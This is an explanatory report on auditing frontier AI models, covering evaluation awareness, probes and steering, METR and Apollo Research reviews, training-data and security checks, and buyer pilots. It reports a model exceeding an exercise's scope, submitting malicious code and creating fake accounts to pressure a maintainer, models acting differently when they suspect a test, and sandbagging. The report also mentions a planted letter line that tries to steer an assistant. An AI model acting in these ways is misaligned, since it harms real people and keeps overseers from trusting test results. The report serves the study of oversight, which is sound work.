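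The written reasoning rarely revealed the effect. In the main run, a judge model found explicit mention of a possible test in 1.5 per cent of 14,066 trials and of the user's identity in 0.84 per cent. In the comparison across models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning, but the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3 per cent of the time and still changed their answers. An evaluator who searches the reasoning for words like "test" and finds few therefore learns little about what the model has noticed.

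Evaluation scenarios are full of invented people and companies, so they may miss behaviour that appears only with real ones. A model may also recognise the auditors, who belong to a small field and publish under their own names. Auditors can at least repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account to see whether the results change.

### When a model mistakes reality for a test

Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake in July 2026, during the AISI cyber tests in which agents acted against real systems. The model was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reported in October that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious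 code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results with other developers' models.

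Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. The incident is a strong answer to the argument that bad behaviour in a presumed simulation is no more worrying than a person's conduct in a video game, since the maintainer was real and the model had poor reasons for believing otherwise. Bad behaviour in a test therefore counts against a model whatever it believed, but good behaviour counts for less if the model may have known that people were watching.

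XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in these investigations, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Either better training or a better ability to recognise the test could explain the improvement. If two organisations with far more than a week to investigate cannot agree, a short audit that finds an improvement over the previous model will not establish which explanation is right.

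### What internal inspection adds

Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. They would need white-box access to measure it.

One method is to detect from a model's activations whether it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers compare the activations produced by prompts that resemble tests with those produced by prompts that resemble real use. They can then build a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the same difference in new activations. Using probes and a tool that turns activations into words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5 per cent of the cases it examined with Claude Mythos Preview, while the model voiced awareness in 0.8 per cent. In later work with another tool for describing activations, signs of awareness appeared 16 per cent of the time, although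 the model never mentioned it. An evaluator who read only the model's reasoning would have missed most of these cases.

The other method is steering, in which researchers suppress the model's internal pattern associated with being in a test, run the scenario again and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and concluded that awareness of being tested probably reduced concerning behaviour modestly. It judged that a version far less aware of tests would have behaved only slightly worse than the scores suggested, and still substantially better than the older Opus 4.1.

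Steering could address the invoice example by making Model B behave as it would on a real job. However, the probe finds only the pattern that the researchers' examples brought out, and suppressing that pattern may disturb other parts of the model. A rise in misbehaviour after steering is a problem worth investigating, but if nothing changes, the model may be trustworthy or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern.

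Apollo Research recommends that evaluators get a model's raw reasoning and activations, versions of it with fewer safeguards, and the right to train it further. It also recommends giving outside evaluators steering tools equivalent to any the developer has. Developers have good reason to worry that their models could be stolen, so Apollo Research suggests isolated environments, while acknowledging that someone still has to build them. Apollo Research would benefit from this access, but its argument is more persuasive because much of it rests on results that developers published about their own models.

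There seems to be no public count of the independent people who can do this work, but the examples suggest there are few. Anthropic's own staff did the probing and steering on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and Apollo Research edited o3's reasoning in a joint project with OpenAI. Most outside evaluators have had only black-box access, so they have had little chance to practise on the strongest models. The six METR employees now at Anthropic have much closer access, but they may not all specialise in examining models' internals.

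Even specialists would struggle to finish in a few days, because they would have to build probes for a new model, check them on cases with known answers and then repeat the behavioural tests with steering. A developer could save them much of that time by sharing the tools its staff had already built, though the evaluators would still have to check that the tools worked.

### Why Apollo Research gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

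Apollo Research faced this problem in January 2026, when it received the second of its two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 with eight weekdays left before the launch.

In preliminary tests, an Anthropic model often remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo Research judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take too long to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card and released the model on schedule.

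Apollo Research could have run its usual scenarios on Opus 4.6 and reported the rate of covert actions. A low rate would have reassured many readers, even though it deserved less weight than the results beside it in the system card. By declining, Apollo Research told readers that the usual tests no longer supported the usual conclusion for this model, and that it lacked the time to design better experiments. The decision was neither a sign that Opus 4.6 was misaligned nor a finding that it was safe.

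Preliminary tests can reveal serious misbehaviour even when they cannot rule it out, so a short account of the scenarios, the number of runs and how often the model suspected it was being tested would have been more useful than declining to give an assessment. The account would have needed a prominent warning against reading it as a pass.

The episode is informative only because Anthropic published it. If a developer's system card leaves out evaluators who declined because they felt unable to reach a conclusion, the outside evidence looks stronger than it is. The missing assessment also did not delay the launch. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for making such decisions was "breaking down".

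### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's argument for its later models draws on more than behavioural tests. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2", among others, concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, so they would find it hard to do serious damage unnoticed. It expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, and considers severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undiscovered very unlikely. It thinks monitoring and other protections would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment.

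Anthropic considers hidden, pervasive misalignment very unlikely on four grounds: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment assessment of them. In its view, each ground alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the stronger conclusion rests on all four together.

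That step depends on how independent the grounds are. Suppose each has a one in four chance of misleading Anthropic. If they fail independently, all four mislead it about once in 256 times. If a common cause makes them all fail together, the chance stays at one in four. Evaluation awareness could be a partial common cause, since it can distort the assessment of the current models and may also have distorted the tests behind Anthropic's experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that awareness may be more common than it believes.

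On 20 October METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

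METR's agreement with Anthropic concerns what those models could do in July 2026, so a press summary saying only that METR agreed would be accurate but misleading. The conclusion does not carry over to a more capable successor, which could behave the same way in tests without the protection of limited capability. Evaluators also have to measure how limited a model's capabilities are, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. Training the model further on the task can sometimes expose this, if the developer allows it.

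Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's earlier review of the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had also drawn on METR's own measurements of that model and on preliminary results from unreleased evaluations (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review but did neither. In response to Anthropic's comments on the draft, METR made minor changes, including some to the review's methodology, but did not change its conclusions. The METR team that entered Anthropic's offices that month works on better terms, since Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

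Anthropic concedes part of METR's case by listing among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow. The two organisations differ mainly on how much confidence is still justified given such limitations. METR's position seems better supported because it relies less on the evidence that evaluation awareness is most likely to distort.

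### Behavioural claims that a short audit can support

An audit of one or two weeks can establish that a model misbehaved in a described situation. It can also report how often this happened, how many runs there were, and in what share of them the model said it suspected a test or showed signs of suspicion internally. These findings are about behaviour under test, and they are most useful to a buyer whose own use closely resembles the tested situation.

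The auditor can also test whether a particular cue changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 2 per cent of runs that contain an obvious sign of a test and in 4 per cent of runs without it. About 1,140 independent runs of each kind would give the auditor an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 20 runs an hour, both sets together would take just under five days. A clear difference is good evidence that the obvious version of the test understates how often the model breaks its instructions. If the auditor finds no difference, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

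Comparisons between models need more caution. An auditor can say that a new model misbehaved less often than its predecessor on the same scenarios, but cannot call it better behaved in general without evidence that it is no better at recognising the scenarios as tests. Steering or realistic material from real use can provide some of that evidence. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its auditing model a sample of transcripts from high-stakes internal work so that it could write more convincing scenarios. An outside evaluator could ask for similar transcripts.

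A short audit cannot establish that a model is honest, will stay within its instructions or has no hidden aims. Neither a clean record nor the model's own assurances are enough, as Mythos 5's answers about harming real people showed. A longer audit with white-box access could make such claims more plausible, but Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months.

Monitored use gives better evidence of some behaviour than testing does. Before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic was most worried about long, networked tasks, which it had found hard to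 test in a short period. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. An auditor with only a week can still examine the records of such use if the developer kept them and is willing to share them.

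## Checking training data, security and company practice

An auditor can examine some evidence, such as records of monitored use, without running the model. Claims about what went into a model, who could steal it and whether the company kept its promises are mostly checked this way, using files, logs, system settings and interviews. Evaluation awareness matters much less for this evidence, since reading the log of a past training run does not change it. Missing records are a greater concern, because the developer usually decides which records the auditor sees.

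### Training data

To establish where the data came from, an auditor would inspect licences, web scraping records and the log of which files the training software actually read. The log helps reveal whether a developer has shown auditors one dataset and trained on another, by mistake or deliberately. If a training run consumed 20 trillion tokens and the files shown contain 17 trillion, the developer has to account for the other 3 trillion. The explanation may be innocent, such as repeated passes over the same text.

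The public gets much less. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's July 2025 template asks for the main types of source, the size of the data in broad ranges, the names of large public datasets and the largest 10% of scraped web domains. A reader may learn that a developer scraped a particular journal's website, but not which articles it kept.

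Outsiders have rarely seen the training data itself. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sorted evaluators' access into three levels and called the highest "more innovative" than the current state of the art. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) placed full training data at that level. Evaluators at the lowest level get minimal documentation, and those at the middle level get descriptions of the data and the results of the developer's own tests.

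The best-known inspection of a leading developer's training data came out of a lawsuit. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and the Daily News told a US court that they and their experts had spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on machines the company provided. They said OpenAI engineers had erased search results saved on one machine, though they had no reason to think it was deliberate. OpenAI disputed that any files were lost. The case shows that outsiders can search training data under controlled conditions, although the lawyers were looking for their clients' own articles, which is easier than judging a whole dataset. No third-party evaluator appears to have published a comparable inspection for safety purposes.

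An auditor checking whether test questions were in the training data should search the data for them instead of sampling it. For SecureBio's 322 virology questions, the auditor would search for distinctive phrases from each one. The auditor can first convert the phrases into codes and compare those with codes made from the data, so that the developer does not receive the questions. This search misses translations and paraphrases. If it finds nothing, the auditor can report that the exact wording was absent from the files searched, but not that the model was never trained on the material.

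Random sampling does little to show that dangerous material is absent. Suppose a dataset has 10 billion documents, and specialists read 3,000 chosen at random without finding a dangerous one. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.1 per cent of the dataset, or 10 million documents, could still be dangerous. If an error-free AI classifier read 3 million random documents and also found none, the limit would fall to 10,000, which could still be enough to teach a model something harmful.

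Samples are more useful for testing the developer's filter. Specialists could collect 500 hazardous documents that the developer has not seen and run the filter on them. If it removes 475, it misses about 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 7 per cent. If the original data held 100,000 similar documents, about 5,000 probably got through. The auditor would also need logs showing that the same version of the filter ran on all the data before training. Even then, the test would show only that the filter removed most material of this kind. The model might piece hazardous knowledge together from what remained, so a claim that it lacks this knowledge still needs capability tests.

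This work takes engineers who know how developers process data at this scale and specialists who can recognise a dangerous document. Two weeks is probably enough for the searches and the filter test if the developer already has a searchable index and complete logs. Otherwise the auditors could spend most of that time building the index. Cryptographic tools may eventually let outsiders check data without seeing it, but Charnock and colleagues think the tools must become more efficient first.

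### Security

Information-security auditors already check much of what protects an AI company. They inspect lists of accounts, software updates, building access, staff vetting and records of past incidents, often against standards such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2. Inspecting how the controls are set up may take a few weeks. To conclude that the controls worked for six months, the auditor needs six months of records, which a well-run company will already have.

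The audit's conclusion covers only the systems in the agreed scope. A company could hold a valid certificate for the product its customers use even though the certificate doesn't cover the research computers that store its model weights.

Other parts of the job need people who know AI systems. A thief who copies the weights gets the model and can remove its safeguards, so an auditor should check how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. With a limit of 1 gigabyte an hour, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 83 days, if the limit covers every route out. An auditor should also check who could tamper with the training data and what information the model's interface exposes. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design.

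AI agents inside the company are a newer concern because they may hold permissions that a security auditor would normally expect only staff to have. In three weeks, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but that METR has not verified this. The audit is therefore evidence that the weaknesses existed, but not that OpenAI has fixed them.

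### Risks that evaluators create

Each outsider with deep access gives an attacker another way in. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, identified seven risks through three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. Google supported the project. The table lists the risks with examples and safeguards, several of which Charnock and colleagues also discuss.

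| Risk | How it could arise | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An intruder copies weights from an evaluator's computer | An interface for studying the model without receiving its weights |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone trains a rival model on the answers | A cap on requests |
| Model manipulation | A tester alters the version customers will use | A separate copy for testing |
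| Safety bypass | A leaked transcript teaches attackers a jailbreak | Limits on who can read transcripts |
| Accidental exposure | An evaluator leaves files open to the internet | A reading room at the developer's office |
| Credential compromise | A thief steals an access key | Logins that work only on approved devices |
| Access persistence | An account still works after the audit | Accounts that expire automatically |

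Evaluators have already had some of these problems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*, the thieves used it for three weeks. A developer had given METR the credits they used, which would have cost a customer about $29,000 a day. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, and the stolen key worked only for public models. The theft of a key to an unreleased model without filters could have done far more damage.

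METR (2026) had described its security measures in February. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, computers run only approved programs, and researchers see transcripts only from the models they have permission to study. A developer can reasonably ask any evaluator for similar protections, though a small organisation will have to pay for them from the budget that funds its research.

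Safeguards can also weaken the audit. A cap on requests protects the developer from copying but reduces what the evaluator can rule out. Logging everything an evaluator does would help trace a leak but would conflict with AISI's request that developers not keep its prompts. A sensible compromise is to record who connected, when and to which system, without keeping the prompts. Developers also need staff to set this up, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate it. If the testing window is only five days, the setup has to be finished before it opens.

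### Keeping promises and making adequate ones

For an auditor of company practice, checking whether a company kept its promises is a very different job from judging whether the promises were good enough. Suppose a developer promises to review every alert about its AI agents within 24 hours. If the logs are complete, the auditor can use a script to compare the time of each alert with the time of its review, which takes minutes for a whole year of alerts. Checking that the logs are complete takes longer. The auditor might compare the list of monitored systems with the company's computing bills, then interview engineers separately about systems that appear in only one of the two. A week may be enough to check one promise like this, and an experienced financial or security auditor could lead the work.

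It is harder to say whether 24 hours is fast enough. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and the monitoring may not raise an alert. To judge this, evaluators must understand both the agents and the ways they could cause harm, and they have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra observes that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify.

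California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and then follow it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains that regulators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose evidence and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It does not require the yearly third-party audits that Illinois has since adopted.

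A year after the law passed, California still had to settle how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail largely determines what anyone can audit. A commitment such as "We test for biological risks before major releases" is hard to break, because the company decides what counts as a test and as a major release. An auditor could more easily check a specific commitment, such as "We test the final checkpoint for at least ten working days". But a company can face a civil penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to prefer the vaguer commitment. Unless regulators insist on detail, the companies that promise the most could be the easiest to penalise.

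Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They call the law a critical first step. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what an evaluator can learn from a company's records and staff. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it could not learn by testing a released model. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for such acceleration.

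METR had examined the subject before with less information. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised in public. In its first review, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

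For the new assessment, METR placed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, or roughly 140 person-days. The earlier staffing estimate allowed 160 for one risk evaluation. METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on computing power, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

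Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

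That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions, such as different ones about how task difficulty is distributed, and the estimate was 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The public benchmark data therefore support some acceleration but do not establish a doubling. METR's confidence in the higher figure came partly from evidence that readers cannot see.

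METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, if the rate rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else 0.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

Other measures give very different numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's published statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

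| What the figure describes | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's sense of their own speed | About 12 times | Informal polls |
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's published figure |
| A researcher's total output | More than 2 times | Kwa's economic models |
| Rate of improvement in benchmark scores | About 1.9 times | METR's main analysis |

All four could be accurate, because writing code faster does not shorten a training run or show a researcher which experiment to try next. An auditor checking a claim that AI has made research "faster" first has to find out which of the four the company means.

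#### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had set out the general approach three weeks earlier. Some information could help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators would see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show rivals how to speed up. That reason is plausible here, because a list of what makes AI research faster would be valuable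 to any competitor. But the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, as METR pointed out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so its assessment doesn't support any claim Anthropic makes about that split.

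Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The dropped check supports the point about authority. On closeness, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR also published criticism of Anthropic knowing that it could lose access to companies in future as a result, which one would not expect from Gyges's account.

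#### The understated acceleration

Some of that criticism concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

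The public wording was literally consistent with Anthropic's estimate. An auditor who only compared the sentence with the company's records would have passed it, even though a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3 or 1.5. METR caught the problem because it had the private version and asked whether the public one gave a fair impression.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

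METR published its review 113 days after the date the August report covers. If its estimate of the acceleration is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in those 113 days as it would previously have made in seven months.

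## What a buyer can verify before signing a contract

A public body or company buying an AI product usually gets a demonstration, a price and a folder of documents, whereas METR could interview Anthropic's staff and read its private figures. The seller has often built the product on another company's model, adding its own instructions, a search tool and links to the customer's records. It may never have seen the model's weights or training data, in which case it cannot show them to the buyer.

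A buyer can test the product on its own work, which METR and AISI lack. A benefits agency, for example, holds thousands of past claims, knows how each one ended and employs people who can recognise a bad decision. From these it can find out whether the product does the agency's job, which no general test of the underlying model would establish. It can learn much less about rare failures or about how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

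### Sorting the seller's claims

A buyer with a purchasing deadline can list the claims that matter to the purchase, sort them by how it could check them, run a pilot on its own data, and then write duties into the contract to cover what the pilot could not settle.

The list should be short. A claim belongs on it if the buyer would reject the product, or use it differently, after learning the claim was false. The table sorts some claims a benefits agency might hear.

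| Seller's claim | How the agency can check it | What to do before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of claim files are accurate | By testing | Run the product on closed cases |
| Staff work faster with it | By testing | Compare staff with and without it |
| Nobody will train a model on claimants' data | From documents | Get the promise in writing, covering the model's developer too |
| The product uses a particular model | From documents | Get the exact version and the date of its last change |
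| The assistant will never exceed its instructions | Nobody has established this | Restrict what it can do and keep logs |

Neither a pilot nor a document will settle the statement in the last row, so it needs a different response from the others. An assistant that can read claims but cannot change them or send letters can do less damage if that statement is false.

### Certificates, questionnaires and system cards

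Sellers often answer questions about safety with a management-system certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. The certificate means an outside certifier found that the company had the processes the standard requires, such as assigning responsibility for AI risks and reviewing them regularly. The certifier does not measure how accurate the product is, so two sellers with the same certificate could have error rates of 1 and 10 per cent. The buyer should check whether the certificate belongs to the seller, the model's developer or both.

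A questionnaire gives the buyer the seller's own account, which can be worth little without follow-up, as California's experience shows. A 2023 state law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated systems, meaning those that assist or replace human decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. About 200 agencies reported none in 2025, according to CalMatters' *State claims there's zero high-risk AI in California government*. Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson requested the records behind that answer and received one spreadsheet with the word "no" beside each agency, they write in CalMatters' *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail*.

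The answer was wrong, because the state's prisons had used COMPAS, software that scores prisoners, for at least a decade, as KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) points out. For the next inventory, the California Department of Technology surveyed 182 agencies and interviewed those that reported a high-risk system. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use, including software that looks for fraud in unemployment claims. Six other agencies first reported systems but then decided that theirs did not meet the definition.

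Asking follow-up questions helped, but each agency still decides for itself what counts as high-risk, and those that answered "no" were not interviewed. Copeland and Glaberson name two known systems missing from the new list. A buyer's questionnaire has the same weakness, because the seller decides what each question means and can easily answer yes to one like "Do you test for bias?" The buyer will learn more by asking for the error rate in each language, the number of cases, the product version and the date of the test, and then speaking to the person who ran it.

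The system card for the underlying model is useful mainly as a list of things to test. If the developer reports that the model sometimes exceeds its permissions, the agency can check for this in the pilot. But the developer tested the model without the seller's instructions and search tool, perhaps in a different version, and almost certainly not on benefit claims. A model that did very well in the developer's tests could still summarise the agency's files badly because the search tool retrieves the wrong pages.

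### Why a pilot needs a comparison group

A trial in Colorado shows that buyers can be misled when they run a pilot by giving staff the product and asking whether they like it, as many do. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested an assistant that drafts follow-up questions for officials who decide unemployment claims. Eight officials worked on 200 past claims, switching each week between using the assistant and working alone. Six reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

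When officials used the assistant, they saved an average of only 4 seconds per draft compared with working alone, and the quality did not clearly improve. Yet all eight officials found it useful. In a small set of comparisons, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts 54 per cent of the time and the questions the agency had originally sent 31 per cent of the time. An agency could easily have bought the product based on the officials' opinions and these comparisons.

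The trial's comparison group, officials working alone, also did better than the historical record. Without that group, their improvement would have gone unnoticed. They may have been more experienced than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew they were in a study. The assistant might still help some staff. The two officials who said it often suggested new topics wrote better questions with it, but two people are too few to rely on. The trial used a small, older model that could run on the state's own computers. A current product might do better, but an agency would need the same kind of comparison to find out.

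Each task needs its own test. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) first tested public-sector staff without AI, then gave a randomly chosen group an AI tool. On a task about understanding documents, the group with the tool scored 17 per cent higher for quality than the group without it and was faster. On a data task, the group with the tool scored 12 per cent lower.

Some effects take longer to appear than a purchasing timetable allows. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles County that gave 61 caseworkers access to a chatbot that explains the rules of benefit programmes. Use declined over time, and the sample was too small to show whether the chatbot reduced the burden on staff. The paper also estimates that the chatbot improved accuracy by an average of 40 per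 cent in a separate trial with 125 caseworkers, but the questions were hypothetical. The organisation that built the chatbot also led the evaluation, though with university co-authors.

### A six-week example

Suppose a benefits agency decides 50,000 claims a year and has six weeks to choose an AI assistant that summarises claim files and drafts letters asking for missing information. The staffing figures are illustrative, and the design borrows from the Colorado trial.

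| Week | Work | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sort the claims, question the seller, remove any ban on testing from the draft contract | 8 |
| 2 | Set up the product securely, choose closed cases, write a marking guide | 14 |
| 3 | Check 300 summaries against the files and try to mislead the assistant | 20 |
| 4 and 5 | Eight caseworkers spend half of each day on closed cases, with and without the assistant | 40 |
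| 6 | Compare the letters, analyse the results, settle the contract | 16 |
| Total | | 98 |

Caseworkers and their managers account for most of the 98 days. The agency needs a statistician and a security tester for only a few days each, so this testing takes very little time from the few people who can evaluate frontier models.

In week 3, staff look for summaries that leave out a fact that could have changed the decision. Each summary takes 20 minutes to check, and a second person rechecks 60 of them, so the work takes 120 hours, or 16 days. Staff spend the other four days trying to mislead the assistant, for example by adding a line to a claimant's letter that tells it to recommend approval.

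If six of the 300 summaries have a serious omission, the rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent. That would be roughly 370 to 2,150 claims a year. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how often caseworkers miss such facts without the assistant, so the agency should measure that too. If no summary has a serious omission, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, by the rule for clean runs used earlier.

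An overall failure rate can hide a higher rate in a smaller group. If only 30 of the files come from claimants who wrote in Spanish, and all 30 summaries are good, the failure rate among those claimants could still be nearly 10 per cent. If the agency deliberately chose 100 such files and all the summaries were good, that upper limit would fall to about 3 per cent.

In weeks 4 and 5, each caseworker handles 20 closed cases with the assistant and 20 without it, in random order. Each of the 160 cases goes to two caseworkers, only one of whom uses the assistant on it. Reviewers then compare the two letters for each case without knowing which one was written with the assistant.

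Suppose a case takes 50 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. With 160 cases in each group, the trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a saving of about 9 minutes, or nearly a fifth of the average. If the seller promises a saving of 10 per cent, or 5 minutes, the agency would need about 565 cases in each group. These figures are optimistic because they treat cases handled by the same person as independent. The agency could respond by linking part of the price to the time saved in the first year.

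Before it sees any scores, the agency should decide what result would lead it not to sign. By week 6 it will have spent nearly 100 person-days on the work, and a disappointing result will be easy to explain away.

The timetable also depends on the agency already having a secure environment to run the product in and permission to use claimants' data. The researchers chose Colorado partly because it had such an environment and managers willing to release staff. Each official there handled ten claims a week, and the trial lasted at least five weeks. An agency without these could sign a short contract for a paid pilot and leave the main purchase until afterwards.

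### Duties to write into the contract

A buyer can test a product only if the contract allows it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly bought an AI product under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The seller removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest that the school may have had more bargaining power than it expected, or that the clause was standard text.

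For the benefits agency, useful terms might include these:

- The seller gives 20 working days' notice before changing the model or its instructions, and keeps the old version running in the meantime.
- The seller reports serious failures within three days, including those that affect other customers or that the model's developer has disclosed to it.
- The agency may re-test the product at any time and share the results with outside evaluators.
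- The agency may suspend the product and stop paying if it fails a re-test.

If the seller objects that it may not hear about changes in time to give notice, it can at least promise to pass on any notice on the day it arrives and let the agency pause its use of the product.

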